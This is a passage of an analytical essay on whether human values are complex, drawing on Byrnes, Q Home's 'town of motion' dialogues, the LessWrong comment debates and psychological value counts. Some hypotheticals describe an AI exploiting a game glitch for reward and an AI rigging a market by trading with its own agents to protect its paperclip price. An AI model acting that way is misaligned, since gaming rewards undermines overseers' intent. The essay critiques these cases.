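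In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes tries to work out what the inborn part contains. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with random content, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the brainstem and follows rules set by the genome. Compassion, spite and the sense of justice depend on the Steering Subsystem reacting to events such as an insult. But the brain represents an insult as one of countless unlabelled patterns that it has learned. Byrnes calls this obstacle, which Turner also described, the symbol grounding problem.

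Fear of spiders illustrates part of his solution. The brainstem contains a crude detector for small scuttling shapes, which sometimes reacts to centipedes and misses spiders that sit still. When it fires, it causes a jolt of alarm and forces attention onto the spider. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts accompany the alarm. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to trigger the reaction. The genome can therefore attach fear to the concept of a spider without specifying where in the brain that concept will form.

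The inborn detectors for social drives respond to faces, voices and ways of moving. Byrnes hypothesizes that they make the brain briefly stop attending to its own bodily feelings, so that it treats any feeling that arises at that moment as the other person's. Another circuit makes it rewarding when people we like feel pleasure, and unpleasant when people we hate do. This circuit could also make us want to be admired, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us.

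When he first published the sketch, Byrnes was very confident about the inborn detectors and learned associations, fairly confident about how people read others' feelings, and much less confident about particular social drives. If the general mechanism is right, the genome's inability to find a concept is weaker evidence that it can't make people care about it. The mechanism also leaves some fairly intricate machinery to specify, including a rule for when to feel compassion or spite. A learner with human experiences but without this machinery might understand human values perfectly well without sharing them.

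### Whether values look complex because needs are met

The researcher David Manheim has argued that human values are complex only because people now satisfy their basic goals easily. Early humans wanted to eat, have sex, win fights over resources, and protect their relatives and friends. Scarcity left little room for anything else. Once food is abundant, people develop elaborate preferences about flavours. Fighting over resources turns into competition for status, and contraception separates sexual desire from reproduction, so tastes multiply. Protecting one's group gives way to difficult questions about strangers and animals. Manheim thinks that once a drive goes beyond its original purpose, noise largely determines its direction.

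Commenters questioned how much of this is noise. One argued that once people have met their material needs, they mostly want status, a desire as basic and universal as hunger. Manheim answered that it is arbitrary whether status comes from tennis, a video game or academic citations. The commenter agreed but did not see why this should count as complexity of value, since it looked more like one simple value that people pursue wherever they can.

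Another commenter doubted that values had changed so much, saying that hunter-gatherers also like happiness, meaning and recognition, as people who have talked to them can report. A third thought that Manheim had conflated moral values with preferences. This commenter argued that people can disagree about food without any moral problem, since each can eat what they like, and that societies need strict rules about who eats what mainly when food is scarce.

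Scarcity may also conceal preferences that already exist. A starving man eats whatever he finds, so his choices don't show whether he prefers cinnamon to nutmeg. The thesis concerns what people would want across all possible futures, including ones with plenty of food, so a full description of his values during the famine would have to include any such preference.

If Manheim is right that abundance creates preferences by accident, then abundance makes values more complex rather than only revealing complexity that was already there. However many preferences arose this way, they would still be for things people want, though on reflection people might not mind losing some of them.

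### What an intricate world says about values

A complicated world, with its cuisines, religions and sports leagues, does not by itself show that human values are complex. Wei Dai has warned against treating complexity of value and complexity of outcome as the same thing, though his main example is of complex values leading to a simple outcome. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of constant pleasure. While it has no way to do this, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it handed its values to a powerful AI, the resulting universe would be quite simple, even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than ours.

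Dai thinks humans might resemble the alien to some extent. Many desires are easy to satisfy, and perhaps only a few would still take more resources to satisfy if people had a whole galaxy's worth. An AI with just those few values might then deliver almost everything people want. He notes that this assumes each value adds to the total independently. If losing boredom would ruin the rest, as Yudkowsky believes, an AI would need that value too, however few resources it takes to satisfy.

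A commenter made the converse point that a single criterion or goal can produce complex results. Natural selection has one criterion, and it led to beetles, orchids and whales. A program that only tries to win at Go develops very intricate play. An AI that wanted only pleasure could also behave in complex ways, since it would have to master space travel and nuclear fusion to fill the universe with pleasure.

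Others replied that these results might only look complex. If the set of possible outcomes is finite and easy to specify, a short program can check every outcome and select the one that a simple goal ranks highest. The selected outcome then has low Kolmogorov complexity, however elaborate it looks. But a simple goal may have many equally good solutions, some of them complex. The equation sin(x) = 0 holds whenever x is a whole number times pi, and that whole number can be millions of digits long with no pattern. The participants came close to agreeing that a simple problem can have complex solutions but will also have at least one simple solution.

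An intricate world is weak evidence of complex values, because its intricacy may have a short description or may come from accidents, such as which animals happened to survive an asteroid. Evidence about values has to come from how people would choose between possible worlds.

### Whether these accounts remove complexity or move it

In Arbital's statement of the thesis, the AI is self-contained, so the total length is the same whether a piece of information belongs to a goal, a concept or a memory. Separating W from V classifies the information without reducing it. But an AI might learn W by studying the world, and its builders would then need to supply only the rest. The belief account therefore leaves them less to specify, provided the AI's concepts match human ones, but it doesn't make value any simpler. Evidence from language models is relevant to whether those concepts match.

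The learning accounts attribute the complexity to experience rather than to the genome. They would help a builder who could reproduce both the relevant experience and the inborn drives that determine what people make of it. Any learner that lives among people could pick up the regular parts. The accidental parts would require a record of individual lives, unless people were content with an indirect specification such as "let everyone have the things they have come to love".

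Among these accounts, the suggestion that people pursue status wherever they can find it comes closest to removing the complexity. If this were true of most human striving, thousands of apparent values would be one value pursued in different circumstances. A full specification of human values would not have to list them all, but it would still have to define status. Byrnes hypothesizes that wanting status is largely wanting other people to feel pleasure when they think of us. Even someone who understood everything else about the world would need to know whose pleasure counts and what to do when winning one person's admiration means losing another's.

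## The view that the complexity lies in the scale a value favours

Q Home argued that a person's values can be complex even if they have only one value and it is easy to state, because that value applies much more strongly to things of some sizes than of others. For example, someone who wants living things to move freely may care a great deal about people, a little about insects and hardly at all about bacteria.

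Q Home made this argument in a draft posted on LessWrong and in the essay that followed, *Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?* It is an informal forum argument, written mostly as two invented conversations, and few people have examined it. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the essay to 7 September 2022 and in 2025 showed it with 3 points from readers' votes and 15 comments. Pope and Turner's essay on shard theory, posted three days earlier, had 255 points. Q Home, who also goes by LemonUniverse, says in a later profile that some of their posts from before 2024 were bad, without naming them, and that they have no mathematical or programming skills.

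### The town whose only value is motion

Q Home wrote a conversation in which a visitor to a small town meets a resident who says that people there have only one fundamental value, motion. Their rule is "never stop living things". The visitor suspects this is an oversimplification and looks for cases where the resident must either break the rule or appeal to a second value. Q Home wrote it after reading an online argument about the limits of bodily autonomy in which everyone seemed to have missed this way of looking at values.

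While they are talking, the resident crushes a bug. The visitor asks whether a bug doesn't count as a living thing, or whether the town trades motion off against something else. The resident replies that protecting the motion of very small things would be self-contradictory. To protect insects, cells and bacteria, the town would have to restrain nearly every larger organism, and even the small things would end up moving less. There are also so many bugs that protecting a little of their movement would require everyone else to give up a lot. The resident also isn't sure that a bug ranks high among living things, and thinks the exact definition should never matter, even in hypothetical cases.

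The first two replies mention only motion, but they depend on how the town measures it. Suppose 1,000 ants each walk 10 metres in a day and one person walks 5 kilometres. If the town adds up distances, the ants' movement counts for twice as much as the person's. If it multiplies each distance by the walker's weight, taking 3 milligrams for an ant and 70 kilograms for a person, the person's movement counts for more than ten million times as much as the ants' combined. Weight can't be the right measure either, because one blue whale would then matter more than a thousand people. The town apparently wants a measure that peaks near human size, which the word "motion" doesn't specify. The remark about how bugs rank adds this information openly. None of the replies explains why the resident had to crush this particular bug, which wasn't in anybody's way.

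The visitor next asks about private houses, since walls stop people from walking where they like. The resident answers that nobody could remove everything that restricts movement, because people would end up floating in space, dead and unable to move. This is a good answer, and it appeals only to motion. Walking requires solid ground, so some obstacles make movement possible. The resident adds that a ban on building would restrict people significantly, while houses restrict them very little and give them private places to move even more freely. This second argument is also about motion, but somebody has to judge which restrictions are significant.

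The resident also says that people don't mind the houses. A wall blocks a person's path whether they mind it or not, so this point appeals to something besides motion. If people's consent makes the wall acceptable, then either the town also cares about consent, or the value it held all along was the freedom to move as one wishes. The resident does speak of "freedom of movement" from this point on. That may still be one value, but it takes longer to define than motion because the definition has to say what counts as a free choice.

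The visitor then asks whether people may touch each other without consent, scream in public or lie down in the road. The resident says that freedom of movement requires agreements, because without them there would be chaos, which restricts everyone, though the town does have some "chaotic" zones. Freedom of movement is enough to explain a rule against lying in the road, just as it explains traffic lights, which stop each driver for a minute so that all of them can get through. But an unwanted touch or a scream needn't stop anybody from going anywhere. The resident could say that people who expect such things will avoid the town square and so move less. A hedonist can offer the same kind of explanation for why we value knowledge or freedom, and both explanations face the same test. If people would still object to unwanted touching when it didn't reduce anyone's movement, they care about more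 than movement.

Finally, the visitor asks whether a majority could vote to lock everyone in a cage, since society would be restricting movement by agreement, just as it does when it bans hitting. The resident replies that the two actions look identical only out of context. Society acts on behalf of motion when people agree not to hit each other, because that value both causes and justifies the agreement, but not when it locks someone up without a good reason. The town would never let a majority decide anything if the majority could then destroy the value at any time.

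This is the resident's best answer. Voting is only a means, and a vote to cage everybody defeats its end, so no second value is necessary. A harder case, which the visitor doesn't raise, is a majority that wants to confine one harmless man because his cottage blocks a road that would let 10,000 others travel much further. Confining him would increase total movement. The resident would presumably refuse, having told the visitor that maximising movement could mean exploiting somebody's freedom for a trivial gain. But a rule against exploiting one person for the benefit of many is a rule about fairness or rights, and valuing movement doesn't by itself determine how movement should be distributed.

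The resident tries to answer this by comparing the value to a soul with several specialised body parts. The parts are micro movement, macro movement, movement in society, movement over a lifetime, and movement at a specific time and place. In this comparison, the parts should work in harmony and not destroy each other. A pluralist would say that these are five separate values whose names share the word "movement".

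### The argument from scale

By the end of the conversation the visitor has given some ground, and the resident states what the town's example is supposed to show. Their conclusions amount to this argument:

1. Whether a person has a single value or many is a philosophical question about how to describe them.
2. Complexity can be "outside of the brackets", so a value that is simple to state may still be complex in the way it applies.
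3. In the town's case, the complexity lies in a bias toward movement at a certain level of the world, neither too small nor too large relative to the people who live there.
4. The bias exists because people live at that level, want to live at it, and perceive the world at it.

Q Home makes the argument about an imaginary town, then extends it to values in general. If human values resemble the town's, most of their complexity comes from the scale they favour rather than from their number or their definitions.

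In support of the first premise, the resident admits that "never stop living things" is a simplification, but calls it a better one than a thousand values of dubious origin. The resident argues that people with a thousand values have to make trade-offs that are impossible to calculate and open to strange kinds of exploitation, and that they keep splitting their moral concepts to remove contradictions that don't matter. But the town has to make trade-offs too. A new house gives its owner more room to move in private and passers-by less room to move in public. Even though both are called "motion", somebody still has to decide how much of one is worth losing for the other.

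The second premise is right about where complexity can be, but moving it outside the brackets doesn't make the full description any shorter.

The third premise is the original part of the argument, and the conversation gives it some support. Several of the resident's answers, most clearly the one about the crushed bug, work only if movement at the scale of human bodies counts for more than movement at other scales. But other answers depend on consent and on protection for the individual, which are not matters of scale. For example, two people of the same size can differ in whether they object to a hand on the shoulder. A bias toward one scale therefore accounts for only part of what the resident cares about, even in a conversation designed to illustrate that bias.

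The words "relative to us" also matter, because ants with values of this kind would presumably favour movement at the scale of ants. The same short instruction, to care most about things near your own size, would then produce different biases in different creatures, and someone who knew how large humans are could work out the human one. The fourth premise suggests something like this, and in 2025 Q Home proposed a more general principle about what people care about. We would need evidence from beyond the town to tell whether the human bias is this easy to derive.

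### Values that are too fine or too coarse

Q Home also describes a value as a membrane, or boundary. Defining a value means defining its granularity. If the granularity is too high, the value destroys itself, and if it is too low, something else "eats" it.

The town's answer about the bug illustrates the first danger. If the rule covered every living cell, nobody could wash their hands or take an antibiotic. Even doing nothing would break the rule, because the immune system constantly kills bacteria. The same problem can arise with short timescales. A rule against stopping anybody even for a moment would prevent a parent from holding a child back at the kerb, and the child might be hit by a car and never walk again.

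Q Home gives no example of a value that something else has eaten, but one would be a town that cared about movement only at the scale of the solar system. The Earth carries everybody around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so people in cages would be moving almost as fast as people outside them. The value would still exist in name, but it would permit anything. A less extreme version would count only the total distance that a country's population travels. The government could then lock up half the people, provided the other half drove more than twice as far.

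These examples all concern scale, although "granularity" suggests resolution, or how finely a value distinguishes between cases. Q Home treats the two as the same, writing that the granularity of a value is its level. But "never stop a cell" is a crude rule about very small things. A traffic code with hundreds of clauses makes far finer distinctions, and it doesn't defeat itself, because all its clauses concern vehicles and people. The town example supports the claim that a value can defeat itself when people apply it at too small a scale and become empty when they apply it at too large a scale, but it gives no reason to think that fine distinctions are dangerous.

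Even the claim about small scales holds only for some kinds of value. An absolute ban on stopping any cell is impossible to obey, but someone could coherently want as much bacterial movement as possible. A powerful agent could pursue that goal by turning the Earth's surface into warm broth, so the resident is wrong to say that protecting tiny things must leave them with less movement. Humans would object to the broth because they care far more about people than about bacteria, not because the plan is incoherent. The bias toward human scale is therefore a separate fact about what people want, and nobody can derive it by checking whether the word "motion" leads to contradictions.

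Q Home recommends finding the right granularity by asking how a value differs from all its worse versions, instead of defining it as a particular state of the world. Someone who values movement would compare it with worse versions, such as one that protects bacteria or one that counts only total distance. This should let people preserve what Q Home calls the moral shape of the value when circumstances change. The advice is sensible for a person, who can usually tell which version is worse, but a reader without human values would need someone to label each version and could not know from a few labels how to judge a new one.

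The concept of granularity came from Q Home's experience of surreal paintings and video-game levels, not from ethics. Each one felt unique and yet connected to all the others. Granularity, which Q Home compared to texture, is how someone splits a place into pieces, and it affects which patterns they notice and which parts they attend to. When a person compares several places, the granularity they assign to one depends on what they assign to the others, somewhat as the probabilities of different events have to fit together. Q Home hoped that granularity would do for descriptions what probability does for beliefs. The essay doesn't contain a mathematical model of granularity, but Q Home asked readers to help build one.

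### One property at several scales

Q Home explained the view more clearly in the comments, after a reader failed to follow a summary of the motion example. An environment contains elements of many sizes, all of which have some property, such as freedom of movement. The fundamental value aggregates this property over several scales, and learning the value means learning how it is distributed among those scales.

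The simplest way to write this down, which is not Q Home's, is as a weighted sum:

V = Σ w(s) × m(s), added up over every scale s

Here m(s) is how much freedom of movement there is at scale s, and w(s) is how much that freedom matters. For the town, w would be close to zero for cells, small for insects, large for people and close to zero again for planets. The property being measured is the same at every scale, so all of the bias towards particular scales is in the weights.

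A weighted sum doesn't quite fit the resident's account, though. Suppose the townspeople have 5 units of movement in private and 5 in public, and a permanent curfew would change this to 12 and 0. With equal weights, the curfew scores higher, 12 to 10. The resident says that the parts of the value shouldn't destroy each other, which suggests that each part also has a minimum that no gain elsewhere can make up for. Setting those minimums takes information beyond the weights, and that information comes from the combination rule rather than from scale.

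Q Home compared the view with preference utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. That theory also describes all of morality with one small value, the satisfaction of a preference, and someone still has to choose how to aggregate it. Q Home called the two approaches two sides of the same thing. The comparison is fair. Many theories combine one value with a rule for adding it up, and Q Home's new suggestion is that the rule mostly assigns weights to scales.

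To show how a machine might learn such weights, Q Home imagined an AI in a video game that has to collect 100 points from five coins in a room. Each coin reappears a while after it is collected. The AI finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very quickly, and is punished for using it. It considers the game at the level of a single coin and at the level of several coins, and concludes that its mistake was getting all of its reward at the first level. From then on, it tries to balance using the glitch with collecting several coins. When it later finds a way to change what coins are worth, it doesn't make one coin worth 100 points, because that would probably be the same mistake.

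This lesson could easily be the wrong one. The punishment fits many other explanations, such as that coins must not reappear faster than normal. An AI that had learned only to spread its reward among the coins could use the glitch on all five and collect 20 points from each. It would satisfy the rule about levels while cheating as much as before. Even in Q Home's account, the AI still uses the glitch some of the time. To learn the intended lesson, it needs to know what counts as playing the game properly, which isn't a fact about scale.

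### The town that asked only for sweets

In the second conversation, a town has built a powerful AI and asked only that its people be able to eat sweets for the rest of their lives. The visitor expects a catastrophe and goes through the possibilities. The AI hasn't stimulated people's brains to produce the taste of sweets, because sweets are objects and not experiences. It hasn't locked everyone in basements with an endless supply, because sweets that people ate non-stop wouldn't be sweets any more. Nor has it given each person one sweet and then killed them all, which the resident compares to giving somebody a dollar and then wrecking their expensive car.

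The AI follows three rules: sweets should exist, they should have a sensible value, and the AI's actions should not sacrifice more than sweets are worth. The resident considers the last two more fundamental, because there may be no way to produce sweets without sacrificing more than they are worth. The general idea is that how much something is worth relative to everything else limits what anyone may do to get it. For example, a person who wants to save their friends from death probably wouldn't use eternal torture to do it.

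This is a reasonable account of what people mean by most requests, but it doesn't show that one simple value can be enough. The AI can't apply the third rule unless it knows what everything else is worth, including lives, freedom and an evening with a good book. The resident says that people can ignore sweets because of their "greater values". So the town's AI has one short request and a complete list of what everything else is worth, and that list contains the rest of human value. Here too the complexity is outside the brackets, but it doesn't come from a favoured scale.

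A commenter added that a system of trade restrains people only while they need each other. Bars of gold are useless to someone alone on a desert island, and an agent that does every job better than everyone else has no reason to stay in the market. Q Home replied that money was only a metaphor, and that the essay had described money losing its worth in a sealed basement. This answers the point about gold but not the one about a very capable agent, which would have to respect human prices for some reason other than its own need to trade.

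Q Home had already discussed a version of the idea with the essayist Gwern. Q Home suggested that an AI that must make paperclips costing one cent each in the human economy could not kill everybody, because that would destroy the economy. Gwern replied that if the price is that of the last sale, killing everybody would freeze it permanently. Q Home then required an active market, and Gwern pointed out that the AI could create one by having its own software agents trade with each other. Q Home answered that nobody could possibly be asking for an AI to take total control over its own reward system, so the AI should recognise this solution as nonsensical and not merely unexpected. This is simpler than listing every way to rig a market, but an AI would still need to know how much control is too much, since any seller influences prices a little.

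### The objections in the comments

The longest criticism came from Abram Demski, whose posts gave the pointers problem its name. Q Home had said that the AI wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human values from the start. Demski didn't see why it wouldn't, because the "proper value" of a paperclip seemed to mean its value to humans. Q Home replied by comparing two people who arrive in a foreign country. One respects laws in general, so she looks up the local ones and obeys them. The other wants to kill people, and obeys the laws only until she has enough power to break them. Q Home wanted an AI like the first traveller, one that could respect systems before it knew the details of any particular one. Demski thought anyone who wants AI to learn values from human feedback would already agree.

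Demski also objected that Q Home had never defined the central terms, such as "money system" and "reward economics". Giving everything a price is compatible with ordinary utility theory, which assigns every outcome a number, but Q Home claimed to be proposing something different. Demski said he needed to know what the system was before asking how to build it or what it would be good for.

Q Home replied that the idea was specific enough to assess without a definition, and offered examples called "X statements". These apply outside ethics, are more specific than moral statements, and become moral guidance when people add their values to them. For example, an AI making paperclips might turn a human into paperclips unless it has a reason not to. A moral reason would be that life or autonomy is valuable, which leaves "life" and "autonomy" undefined. One corresponding X statement is that destroying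 the cause of your task is often meaningless. Another is that killing humans destroys the value of paperclips, since humans use them.

The examples clarify the proposal but don't answer the objection. Several contain words such as "often", and Q Home says that objects can't be worth more than lives "in many economies". A reader who follows instructions literally would need to know the exceptions. Q Home also estimated, with admittedly arbitrary numbers, that there might be ten true X statements for each moral one. If so, replacing moral statements with X statements could make the description of value longer.

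Q Home had also said that the benefits of the idea are a separate question from how to get them, and that knowing the benefits makes the method easier to find. Demski replied that the method was the urgent question, because the benefits already seemed enormous. Everything in the two conversations works out well. The town's AI avoids killing people for sweets, and apparently also avoids making people poor to secure the supply and would resist an invasion by sweet-loving aliens that some warped definition counted as human. Demski compared the idea to somebody's claim to know a quick way to make a billion dollars. A listener would want to hear how to get the money, not what it was for. By the end of his comment Demski was less happy with the comparison, because it was unclear which part of the idea was the money.

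Demski is right about this, and his objection also applies to the argument from scale. One author wrote both the questions and the answers, so the resident always interprets the rule as a decent person would. Another commenter said that the conversations could plausibly have gone in a wildly different direction. For example, a resident with the same rule might ban beds because sleep stops people, or attach the dying to machines that move their limbs. If the visitor objected, this resident could also say "you just need to look at things in context". Like McDowell's "and so on", the phrase helps only a listener who already shares the speaker's sense of what matters.

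Demski also suspected that Q Home was trying to get norms from facts, by having the AI observe how a system works and conclude from this how the AI ought to act. If the AI's description of the system were perfectly accurate, he argued, it would contain only laws that nothing can break, so it couldn't rule out any action. If the description were less accurate, it might rule out actions for bad reasons. For example, an AI might notice a pattern in its own early behaviour, mistake it for a rule, and confirm the rule by obeying it. He added that an AI that learned from the present world might decide that death and suffering are good because they are common.

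Q Home conceded that people would have to provide feedback, and claimed only to narrow the gap between facts and norms. With feedback, an AI could learn that it had been wrong to treat paintings as things it may destroy. But then the norm comes from the feedback, and the proposal looks like the value learning that Demski had in mind. Q Home insisted that it was different, because the AI's hypotheses would have better properties than a vague rule against anything that resembles a glitch. Without an account of how the AI would generate such hypotheses, the difference is hard to see.

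The gap between facts and norms weakens the argument from scale itself less. The resident's claim that people favour a certain level because they live and perceive at it can explain the bias without justifying it. The thesis concerns what people do value, so the argument needs only an explanation. The gap would be a problem only for an AI that had to work out the bias by observation. Such an AI could measure how large people are and what their eyes can resolve, but it would still need to learn from people themselves that they care less about what happens at other scales.

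## Whether values can be counted

The visitor to Q Home's town and the resident agreed that the difference between having one value and having many is a philosophical question. If the difference lies only in how a person is described, part of the dispute between pluralists and their opponents is about wording. Psychologists have been counting human values for decades, and we can use their results to check. If the number of values is a fact about people, separate counts should roughly agree, or at least converge as the methods improve.

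### From 10 basic values to 19

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a widely used list in 1992. He defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide the life of a person or group, and he wanted a set that every society would recognise. He arrived at ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, the last of which covers concern for all people and for nature. His questionnaire had 56 items, and 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered it, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*

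Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Somebody who defies authority acts on self-direction and stimulation but against conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity is across the circle from them. He and his collaborators later compared the circle to the range of colours, which shade into one another. He called his division of the circle "arbitrary" and thought a better one might replace it.

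Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values. They asked whether the definition of each original value had more than one part, then compared the possible splits with earlier questionnaire results, including maps of the answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. Such a map places two questions close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. Self-direction was split into freedom of thought and freedom of action, security into personal and societal security, and universalism into tolerance, concern for everybody's welfare, and protection of nature. Stimulation might have been split into excitement, novelty and challenge, but the questions about these were close together on the maps, so it remained one value.

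Schwartz and colleagues tested the new list of 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students. The questionnaire described 57 imaginary people, three for each value, and respondents rated how similar each one was to themselves. The results supported distinguishing all 19 values, but also merging them back into the original ten or into four broader groups. The researchers tell others to use as large or small a set as suits their purpose.

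The finer list contains new information. In an Italian sample, older people cared more than younger people about nature and everyone's welfare, but less about tolerating people who differ from them. The original list combined all three into one value, universalism, which had hardly any relation to age in an earlier Italian sample.

The finer values predicted people's opinions only slightly better than the original ones. The original values explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in how strongly people agreed that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the finer values explained 16.5 per cent. For the opinion that homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figure rose from 13.0 to 15.3 per cent.

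There is no obvious reason to stop at 19. The earlier data suggested that health might be another value, though its meaning varies between cultures. But *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), which analysed answers from 53,472 people, reports that a revised questionnaire reliably measured only 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups. Even the original ten may be too many for some data, since *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012) reports that studies typically fail to separate some neighbouring values on that list clearly, such as power and achievement.

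Schwartz had also asked whether his ten values covered everything that people in different cultures value. In 1994, after studying almost 26,000 people in 44 countries, he answered that nobody could settle the question definitively, but that virtually every item on the lists from different cultures fitted into one of the ten types (quoted in de Wet, 2022). That is evidence that the circle has no large gaps, but not that there are exactly ten values, since a different number of types could cover the same items, just as either seven or twelve colour names can cover almost any shade.

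Even with a fixed list, people disagree about where one value ends and another begins. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people each rate 30 social media posts for how strongly they expressed each of the 19 values. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement across all the posts was low.

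### Why lists of moral foundations differ

Moral foundations theory, which originally traced moral judgment to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, has a similar history. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards and punishments should match what people contribute or deserve. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies psychologists have mostly studied.) Their three studies had 8,672 participants in total and covered 25 populations. Conservatives tended to score higher than liberals on proportionality and lower on equality, while more religious people tended to score higher on equality and lower on proportionality.

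A concern must do more than form a cluster in a questionnaire to count as a foundation. The theorists also look for signs that people commonly apply it to others' behaviour, that it provokes quick emotional reactions, and that it appears in many cultures. They want evidence that humans are born prepared to acquire it, and an existing evolutionary explanation for it. Several other candidates might qualify, including liberty, honour, honesty and ownership. A rival list of seven includes family, bravery and property but omits purity.

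The theory's founders have never claimed to know the final number. They have written that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five, "but certainly more than one". They also compared their original list to a first map of the continents, and said that one continent might turn out to be two, like Eurasia. The comparison may suggest, contrary to their intention, that more research could not settle the number. Better maps could not settle whether Europe and Asia are one continent or two, because everybody already agrees on where the land is.

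The number of foundations also depends on how researchers ask. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, found only three clusters in the answers of 428 British voters: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. A second sample of 322 gave broadly the same result. But UK Values' *The moral foundations of political ideology in the UK* reports that a nationally representative British survey using the newer questionnaire supported six foundations. Harper and Rhodes also describe the theory as having six foundations, but their six include liberty and treat fairness as a single foundation.

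Some of the pattern in the answers comes from the format of the questions. The original questionnaire asks people how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, and separately asks whether they agree with certain moral statements. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that a model fitted the answers much better if it allowed for the difference between these two kinds of question.

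Better predictions don't show how many foundations there are either. The new questionnaire predicted a range of outcomes better than the old one, and it still did so when Atari and colleagues left out proportionality. So the improvement can't be due only to the extra foundation.

The results are somewhat stable, and seem to favour some ways of grouping moral concerns over others without singling out one. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports support for at least five foundations across 30 societies, although individual questions related to the foundations differently in WEIRD and other societies. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) confirmed the six newer foundations in Ghana, but found only weak support for the two broader groups that earlier research had sorted them into.

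### Three thousand values in five groups

Another way to count values is to look at what someone says in conversation. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude, an AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each answer with short phrases. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer, and counted 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 1 in 2,500.

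A clustering program sorted the 3,307 values into 266 groups, those groups into 26, and those into five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The researchers chose in advance to aim for four levels with five groups at the highest, so the number five reflects their choice and is not a discovery.

The number of values at the bottom also depends on choices about labels. The list includes "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". These could be four values or one value applied in four kinds of situation. A single label would shorten the list without changing anything Claude wrote.

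The researchers also counted 2,483 values that users expressed. To protect users' privacy, they included only values that users stated explicitly, but for Claude they also included values that its answers implied. The counts therefore don't show that Claude has more values than people do.

Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values the researchers found in Claude's answers. Huang and colleagues point out that lists of human values have little room for things like logical coherence. A researcher studying an assistant that edits reports has reasons to distinguish clarity from accuracy and thoroughness, while Schwartz was looking for the goals that guide a person's life. How finely a list divides a subject depends partly on what its author considers worth distinguishing.

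Ordinary speech works similarly. *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* (2024) compares two claims about what makes people buy bicycles: living in a neighbourhood with many families, and living in an affluent neighbourhood with many families. Making the second claim may reveal that the speaker treats affluence as important. Four experiments with 1,323 participants supported the idea that listeners can infer a speaker's values from the level of detail in a claim, if they also know what data the speaker had.

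### What the counts measure

None of these studies measures intrinsic value directly. Schwartz's questionnaire records how much people identify with someone who has a certain goal. A respondent who wants money only for the safety and pleasure it buys could still score highly on the value of power over resources. The moral foundations questionnaires record which moral considerations people endorse, and a hedonist might endorse loyalty because betrayal makes people miserable. Many of the most common values in Claude's answers, such as efficiency and thoroughness, are good mainly as means to something else. The values in Claude's answers are also evidence about its training and its users' requests, and only indirectly about what humans want.

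The statistical methods in the questionnaire studies are also limited because they group questions by how the answers vary together, so they find the ways in which people differ. If everyone cared equally about being conscious, the answers about consciousness wouldn't vary and no cluster would appear for it. Two separate values would look like one if people who held the first strongly always held the second strongly too.

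We can also mistake one value for several. One hedonist may get her pleasure from climbing mountains, and another from keeping up the customs of his village. They would score very differently on stimulation and tradition, even though both value only pleasure. So a hedonist has no reason to dispute Schwartz's results, and the case against hedonism still depends on testing whether people want other things for their own sake.

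### One rule described in two ways

A small example shows how two descriptions of the same morality can contain different numbers of values. Suppose that a society judges restrictions on movement by four yes-or-no features:

- the restriction affects a being of human size
- it is lasting
- the being hasn't agreed to it
- it happens in public

These give 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. A table that records for each case whether the restriction is wrong takes 16 bits.

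Suppose that a restriction is wrong exactly when the first three features are present. Then locking a woman up for a year against her will is wrong, whether in a cellar or on the town square. Holding a child back at the kerb isn't wrong, because it lasts only a moment. Keeping a beetle in a jar isn't wrong either, because beetles are too small to matter.

One way to describe this rule uses a single value, freedom of movement, with conditions on when it applies. For each feature, the description specifies whether it must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. Three options for each of four features give 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, so picking one takes 4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 bits.

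Another description has three values: concern for beings of human size, concern for lasting freedom, and concern for consent. A reader who knows that there are three values needs 2 bits to learn which features they involve, because there are four ways to leave one feature out. Another 3 bits specify the direction of each value, such as whether a lack of consent counts against a restriction or in its favour. One more bit, bringing the total to 6, specifies whether a restriction is wrong if it conflicts with any of the values or only if it conflicts with all of them.

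The number of values has gone from one to three, but the length has hardly changed and every verdict is the same. The difference of a third of a bit comes from the notation. The single-value notation cannot express "any of these", and the three-value notation relies on the reader already knowing how many values there are. A reader who doesn't know this needs 4 bits instead of 2 to learn which features matter, and the total rises to 8 bits, which is still half the length of the full table.

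The same is true of longer descriptions. A short program could rewrite "one value that applies under these conditions" as "several values that count together", or the reverse. If the rewriting preserves every verdict, Kolmogorov complexity hardly depends on how many values a specification names, because the program adds at most a constant to the length, as in translation between Java and LISP.

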